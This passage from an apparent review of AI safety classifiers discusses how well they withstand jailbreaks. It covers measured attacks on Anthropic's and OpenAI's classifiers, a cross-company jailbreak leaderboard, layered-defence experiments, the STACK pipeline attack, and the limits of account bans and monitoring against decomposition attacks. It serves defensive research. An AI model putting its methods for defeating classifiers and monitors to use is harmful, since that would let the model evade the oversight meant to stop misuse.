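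The attack defeated only the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues used a separate jailbreak, found by people, to stop the main model from refusing. This hardly limits the result, because they describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

Success was also a matter of degree. On biological questions not used to develop the attack, answers from Anthropic's guarded model earned an average of 25.5% of the available rubric points, rising to 68% with additional prompting. GPT-5's answers averaged 75.6%. According to Davies and colleagues, these averages exclude empty responses, so they measure the quality of the returned answers, not the share of attempts that worked.

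These query counts show another problem with measuring vulnerabilities per thousand queries. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is a rate of 0.0015 per thousand, lower than any rate in the table for Anthropic's four systems, so a system that this attack defeats looks more robust than any of them. The measure was meant for people typing by hand, and it makes little sense for a program that can send hundreds of thousands of queries for a few hundred dollars.

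#### Which version the institute attacked

Davies and colleagues identify the systems they attacked by date: the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of 27 November 2025, and the one guarding GPT-5 as of 6–7 November. Anthropic began a shadow deployment of its final system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic on 1 December. In a shadow deployment, a new system typically scores real traffic without yet deciding what to block. They therefore probably attacked an earlier version of Anthropic's system, but the dates don't prove this.

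If so, its result neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the new system. The new system's red-teamers worked in a bounty programme, and the institute's attack was a different kind of test.

Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both companies reproduced it with UK AISI and developed measures against it. UK AISI doesn't report how well those measures work. It warns that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough, because the attack is a general method, not a single flaw a company can patch.

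### The same attacks on four companies' models

Companies' own tests can't show whose safeguards are stronger, because each company chooses its own attackers, questions and threshold for success. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran one set of attacks on four leading models in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model, covering weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

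| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI sets a lower threshold for calling an attack universal than Anthropic does in its bounties. An attack that answered seven of eight questions would be universal for FAR.AI but not for Anthropic, which makes the two results of zero universal attacks more impressive.

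The cost figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are what FAR.AI spent searching without finding anything, so $14,200 is a minimum for that search, not for every attacker. The institute's attack on an earlier Anthropic system cost $330 in queries but took months to develop. FAR.AI, which calls its test a floor, used techniques that are already public, and the companies with the strongest safeguards have had time to prepare for those. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use.

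The test covers the whole product, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to classifiers. Google has built probes for Gemini, as described earlier, but the many successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro could mean either that its classifiers missed them or that no classifier covered the domain. The test does show a very large gap between companies against the same known attacks, which readers could not have learned from the companies' separate claims.

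### Claims for the newest systems

A company can also disagree with outsiders about whether a bypass matters. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks after Amazon bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards by presenting a security task as ordinary programming. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the US government responded with an export restriction. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same security holes. Techzine agreed, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Amazon did get the model to do blocked work, but the case is much weaker if a bypass only counts when it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

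The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale for such disputes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the draft, written for cyberattacks, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four points:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of task it works for;
- how easily someone can use it;
- how easily someone can discover it.

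Added capability counts most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. That makes sense for estimating harm, but the same bypass would be rated less severe once people could get the same capability from a rival with weaker safeguards. A severity rating therefore can't replace a measurement of the classifier. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

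Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in the model. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and the finding depends on how hard Anthropic and its testers looked. Anthropic also says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, so the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. Some of the robustness therefore comes from restrictions that also affect legitimate users. Even so, Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

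Two months later Anthropic narrowed the margin. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That could be true, because a classifier that was deliberately blocking harmless requests can stop doing so without letting more harmful ones through. A company can count blocks directly, but to establish equal robustness it has to test both versions with equally strong, adapted attacks.

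A high blocking rate on undisguised tasks isn't evidence that safeguards can withstand disguised ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 trials of a cyberattack benchmark at the first prompt when the user had no special permission. The benchmark measures whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether its safeguards can withstand someone who disguises the task. The 50 trials came from only ten challenges, with five attempts at each. When the user had permission for defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46 trials at some point and four succeeded. When the user had permission for authorised attack simulations, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. Opus 5.5's safeguards therefore have at least three configurations, and a robustness claim has to specify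 which one it covers.

Some robustness claims are based on comparing one classifier with another. After Claude answers, Anthropic has it assess the conversation for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this method catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier. That figure doesn't account for attacks that fool both. Anthropic acknowledges that the method may miss people who deliberately try to evade it.

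OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) emphasizes the whole system, presenting blocking safeguards as one layer alongside model alignment, sandboxing and monitoring. A company that makes this kind of claim can accept that its classifier will sometimes fail, but it then has to show that the other layers catch what the classifier misses.

### Claims for classifiers with public weights

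Meta's main figures for Llama Prompt Guard 2 differ in kind from Anthropic's. The 97.5% recall given earlier is the larger version's result on a fixed set of English texts. The test involved no attacker, so there is no effort or budget to report. The result is also not comparable with the 95% of jailbreaks that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped, because Meta measured the detection of attempts to override instructions, while Anthropic measured the prevention of detailed answers about chemical weapons.

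OpenAI argues for gpt-oss-safeguard mainly on the grounds that it is flexible, since developers can write their own policies for it. *Claudini* reports a high success rate for its white-box search against the smaller version, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's argument. But accuracy at following a policy doesn't imply resistance to an attacker who has downloaded the weights.

Public weights make a claim easier to check because researchers can test exactly the same classifier years later, with better attacks and without the company's permission. Outsiders testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed classifiers depend on the access each company gives them, and the company may have replaced the version they tested by the time they publish.

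## From one classifier to a layered deployment

An attack that gets past one classifier may still fail against a system with several safeguards, because another layer can catch it. Extra layers help most when each misses different attacks.

### How shared failures add up

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers, each of which misses 5% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 50 get past the first layer. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 5% of those 50, so on average 2.5 attacks get through, or 0.25%. If half of what passes the first layer also passes the second, 25 attacks get through, or 2.5%. The second layer is still worth having because it halves the number of successful attacks, but ten times as many get through as would if the layers failed independently.

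For layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the share of attacks that pass both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

When both miss rates are 5%, this comes to 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the share that gets through, and the 2.5% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

These figures are for a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can keep searching needs only one text that both layers miss, so even a very small overlap may be enough.

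Overlap between layers also reduces the number of harmless texts blocked. If each of two layers flags 1% of harmless texts, the system blocks 2% of them when the layers never flag the same text and 1% when they always do. Layers that differ more therefore tend to catch more attacks but also block more legitimate users.

A second classifier adds a layer of defense only if an attack must evade both. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and a stronger one checks only what the first flags, so an attack succeeds if it evades either. If each independently misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses 9.75%, more than either would alone. Developers use cascades to save compute and reduce false alarms, and they can limit the extra misses by setting a low flagging threshold for the first classifier, as Anthropic does.

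### Seven safeguards around one model

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers often recommended stacking safeguards, but nobody had measured whether any pair of them failed on different inputs. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old model with weak safety training:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the main model finds improbable;
- a token-anomaly filter, which blocks text with unusual surface statistics;
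- two probes, one on an early layer of the main model and one on a middle layer;
- an 8-billion-parameter safeguard classifier that checks both prompts and answers;
- a system prompt that encourages the main model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or compliance.

They adapted two automated attacks to each safeguard, using 100 harmful requests. One was a genetic search, which repeatedly selected and recombined candidate prompts. The other was a rewriting attack, in which a language model revised its own prompts after reading the target's replies. An attempt succeeded if an automatic grader judged the answer harmful. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, either because a safeguard blocked them or because the main model refused.

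| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Safeguard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
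| All except the classifier | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

Only the classifier made a large difference against the genetic search. But the rewriting attack succeeded against the classifier about six times as often as the genetic search did, with a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Having fewer candidates probably explains why the rewriting attack did worse against everything else, but not why it did better against the classifier, which evidently detected the genetic search's style of prompt more easily. A developer who had tested only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated the classifier, the strongest layer.

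#### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failure in three ways, because "these layers fail together" can mean different things.

They first tested whether the same harmful requests succeeded against different safeguards when the attacker wrote a new prompt for each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests are easier to get answered even without a safeguard, which can produce a high correlation without shared weaknesses. Repeated runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171.

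The experiment therefore can't show that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness. But multiplying the miss rates of two layers is unsafe when their misses are correlated, whatever the cause. If both layers fail on the easy requests, those requests get through.

The next measurement tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. At the chosen thresholds, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. This correlation reflects two layers that had no effect on these prompts, rather than a subtle weakness they share. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, because otherwise two useless layers look like two layers with the same flaw.

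A high block rate can be misleading too. In the same experiment on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed the number of successful attacks, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

#### Attacking the assembled system

Finally, they attacked the safeguards as one system. Without the classifier, the other six safeguards together cut the genetic search's success rate to 57%, compared with 65% for the aggregator alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted 14%. That calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, and it counts the main model's own failures to give a harmful answer six times, once for each safeguard.

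Counting only the requests that succeeded against all six safeguards separately gives a more careful prediction of 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the ten-point gap between this and the measured 57% to interactions between the layers. But much of the gap may be due to luck in the search, because a request counts towards the prediction only if six separate random searches all succeed, whereas the assembled system faces one search. The likelihood and token-anomaly filters blocked none of the prompts from this search in a separate test, so they had little opportunity to interact, but that pair alone still showed a seven-point gap.

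The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for harmless prompts, where no search was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it refused 398.

Adding the other six safeguards to the classifier reduced successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, which made the system nearly unusable.

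That conclusion applies only to these safeguards, thresholds and old main models, not to layering in general. The method also works poorly for good safeguards, because a layer that blocks nearly every attack leaves too few failures to measure a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that measuring shared failure among effective safeguards is still an open problem.

### An attack built for the whole pipeline

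McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a layered system with stronger classifiers. They placed an input classifier and an output classifier around the open model Qwen3-14B. In their best version, both classifiers were ordinary Gemma 2 language models with 9 billion parameters, prompted with instructions and a few examples. This version stopped more attacks than one built on ShieldGemma, even though Google had fine-tuned ShieldGemma from the same Gemma 2 model for this task.

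The paper set the thresholds so that each system refused 15% of a set of harmless queries. This rate favours the defender, and the paper calls it impractically high. The main test set, ClearHarm, contains requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An answer counted as a success only if the grader gave it the highest harm rating.

Three existing attacks failed on every ClearHarm request against the best system. They could make many attempts per request but didn't adapt to the classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues then developed STACK, which finds a way past each component separately and combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of requests.

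The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks, and the attacker had 40 tries per request. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 3% would be enough to produce that figure. Developing the attack took 507 hours of high-end graphics processor time, or about three weeks on a single processor.

The layers still gave some protection. The best existing attack succeeded more often against the model without classifiers than STACK did against the full system. The additions that defeated the classifiers also made the main model's answers less helpful, much as Anthropic found with its two evasive formats.

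McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute system, which had simpler classifiers built from a different language model, and then used it on the original target. It succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 processor-hours to develop. To save time, they chose the best candidate attacks by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, so the result relied on some access to the target. They argue that an attacker could instead choose candidates by trying them on the full system, but they didn't test this.

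These results may not carry over to systems that check an answer while the main model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues used output classifiers that read only finished answers, and they say their transferred attack wouldn't work against a classifier that checks the answer as it appears. But they also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, so the general approach isn't limited to their own system.

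They also kept the user's question from the output classifier, so that text that fooled the input classifier couldn't directly fool the output classifier too. Anthropic's exchange classifier, by contrast, reads both the question and the model's response. A developer has to choose between giving a layer more context and keeping it separate from text the attacker controls.

### What a block message reveals

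Knowing which layer blocked a message can make a layered system far easier to attack. Suppose there are three layers and one in 1,000 candidate changes defeats each of them. An attacker who can work on the layers separately needs about 3,000 tries. An attacker who learns only whether a message got past all three needs about 1,000³, or a billion.

Real attacks are harder to separate by layer, because a change that defeats one layer can undo a change that defeats another. Attackers can also learn from partial successes. But the example shows why McKenzie and colleagues focus on what a refusal reveals. They recommend running every query through all the stages and making all refusals look similar, for example by having the main model write them. They also recommend keeping classifiers and closely related models private, and building the classifiers from private data or a private base model, to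 address the separate threat of attacks developed elsewhere.

Running every stage would use up most of the compute that a cascade saves. McKenzie and colleagues don't report tests of these measures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Hiding which layer refused a request doesn't stop every search for an attack. Davies and colleagues learned only whether each response was a refusal, but they had a separate jailbreak for the main model, so they could concentrate on Anthropic's classifiers.

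### How well attacks transfer

An attack that transfers from one classifier to another makes both fail. The transfer rate resembles the conditional probability in the 5% example, where half of what passed one layer also passed the next. Measured transfer rates vary widely.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* found that images altered to trigger false alarms on one classifier rarely transferred to other classifiers. The attack succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on the classifier it was developed for and 0.7–3.7% of the time on others. The paper attributes the difference to the classifiers' separate image-processing components, so the result is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

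*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) developed attacks on four small toxicity classifiers and tested the resulting texts on Llama Guard 2. On a collection of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8–3.1% transferred. But Llama Guard 2's policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness, and the classifier correctly classified only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any attack, so the attacks had few correct verdicts to overturn. On a collection of hate speech, which the policy does cover, the transfer rate was 8–15% overall and 31–42% for the toxic texts. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the second classifier was already missing the texts.

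Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, prompts developed against the classifier succeeded against the other safeguards 55–78% of the time, because those safeguards stopped so little, while prompts developed against the other safeguards succeeded against the classifier at most 2% of the time. An attacker who has defeated the strongest layer may therefore need little extra work to get past the rest.

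Low transfer between layers protects a system from an attacker who has studied only one of them. It protects less against an attacker who can optimise one text against several layers at once, or who develops many candidates and keeps those that work.

### Bans and rate limits

A service can suspend accounts that trigger repeated flags and limit how many queries each account sends. These measures mainly hinder attackers who have to search on the live system. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "passed" learns only from queries whose result they can't predict, so an efficient search usually triggers many blocks.

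The UK institute's attack on Anthropic's system, for example, took about 660,000 queries. With a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, sending that many from one account would take nearly two years. With a hundred accounts it would take about a week, so the protection from such a limit depends on how hard it is to obtain accounts.

Attackers who prepare their texts elsewhere largely avoid these limits. STACK's transferred attack used at most 40 live queries per request.

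Even then, a strict ban can help if the finished attack is unreliable. Under the same assumption of equal and independent tries, an attack with a 33% chance of succeeding within 40 tries would have about a 10% chance if a ban limited the attacker to ten. However, some failed tries would be refusals or poor answers from the main model, which might not count towards a ban. If a text worked the first time, there would be no failed tries to count.

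There seems to be no public measurement of how often bans or rate limits stop attacks on a deployed chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reports on its *Transparency Hub* that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement. The totals also cover violations of any Anthropic policy, and they don't measure how many attackers went unnoticed or came back with new accounts.

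The best public evidence that account-level action can work comes from individual cases. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attackers had split their intrusions into plausible-looking requests, and Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting separate sessions. This case shows that such intervention is feasible, but not how often it succeeds.

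### Monitoring many queries together

Monitoring across queries can reveal an attack that is not apparent from any single query. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes two older methods for detecting an attacker's search across queries. One looks for many similar queries from the same account, and the other looks for accounts that send many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. Both can miss attackers who use several accounts, and the first can produce false alarms when legitimate queries are similar, such as successive images from a security camera.

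Monitoring a whole conversation doesn't guarantee detection either. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm from turn to turn. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those. It caught about 12% of the successful jailbreaks and raised an alarm in about 15% of the other conversations. Some of those other conversations may have contained failed attacks, so the alarms weren't necessarily mistakes. The monitor was designed on the assumption that harm scores would rise steadily once an attack began, but in role-play attacks each turn can look harmless.

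#### Linking different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attackers who divide a cyberattack among many accounts. They first built such an attack, which an ordinary monitor caught only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay because the language model reads only a few groups.

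Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81–87% at false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, and the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%.

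This is a real improvement, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% would be a heavy burden on a general chatbot. It would wrongly interrupt about 400 conversations in a test stream of 27,200 harmless ones. Attacks probably make up much less than 1% of real traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months. They sometimes disguised related tasks so well that the monitor put them in different groups, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The exercise also showed that the monitor could help against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text even after switching accounts. This is encouraging for defending classifiers, because someone who searches for an attack on a live system has to send many related texts. But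 Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide evidence.

#### When the service cannot link the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study attackers who split a harmful task into requests that are each permissible. The attackers send the requests from accounts the service can't connect, then combine the answers elsewhere. This isn't evasion as defined earlier, because no single text breaks the policy, so a better classifier for single messages can't solve the problem.

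Sun and colleagues prove that the service's records can look identical whether one person is collecting the answers or several unrelated users are asking innocent questions, so analysing those records alone cannot tell the two apart. A defence can still work if the harmless users who ask similar questions have established accounts and the attacker's accounts are all new, but that advantage disappears once the attacker can retry after a block.

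Suppose the service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from harmless ones and limits blocking to 1% of requests. A four-part task would then succeed on the first attempt about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). With one retry for each blocked part, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time if each block were independent.

The experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality. A defence could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On types of task new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

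Sun and colleagues' result is compatible with the gains that Brown and colleagues measured. Their monitor works when the parts of an attack resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless users who ask for the same things as the attacker. Monitoring should therefore be more useful against a long search for a jailbreak, which can leave thousands of strange and closely related texts, than against a few ordinary-looking questions.

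Timing is another difficulty. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from public reports that current monitoring across queries probably doesn't detect attempts to copy a model through its answers until afterwards. Late detection can still lead to bans and improve the next classifier, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

Against attackers with unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues suggest finding evidence beyond the queries, such as reliable links between identities, or making new identities difficult to obtain. Legitimate users would then have to give up some privacy or find it harder to open an account.
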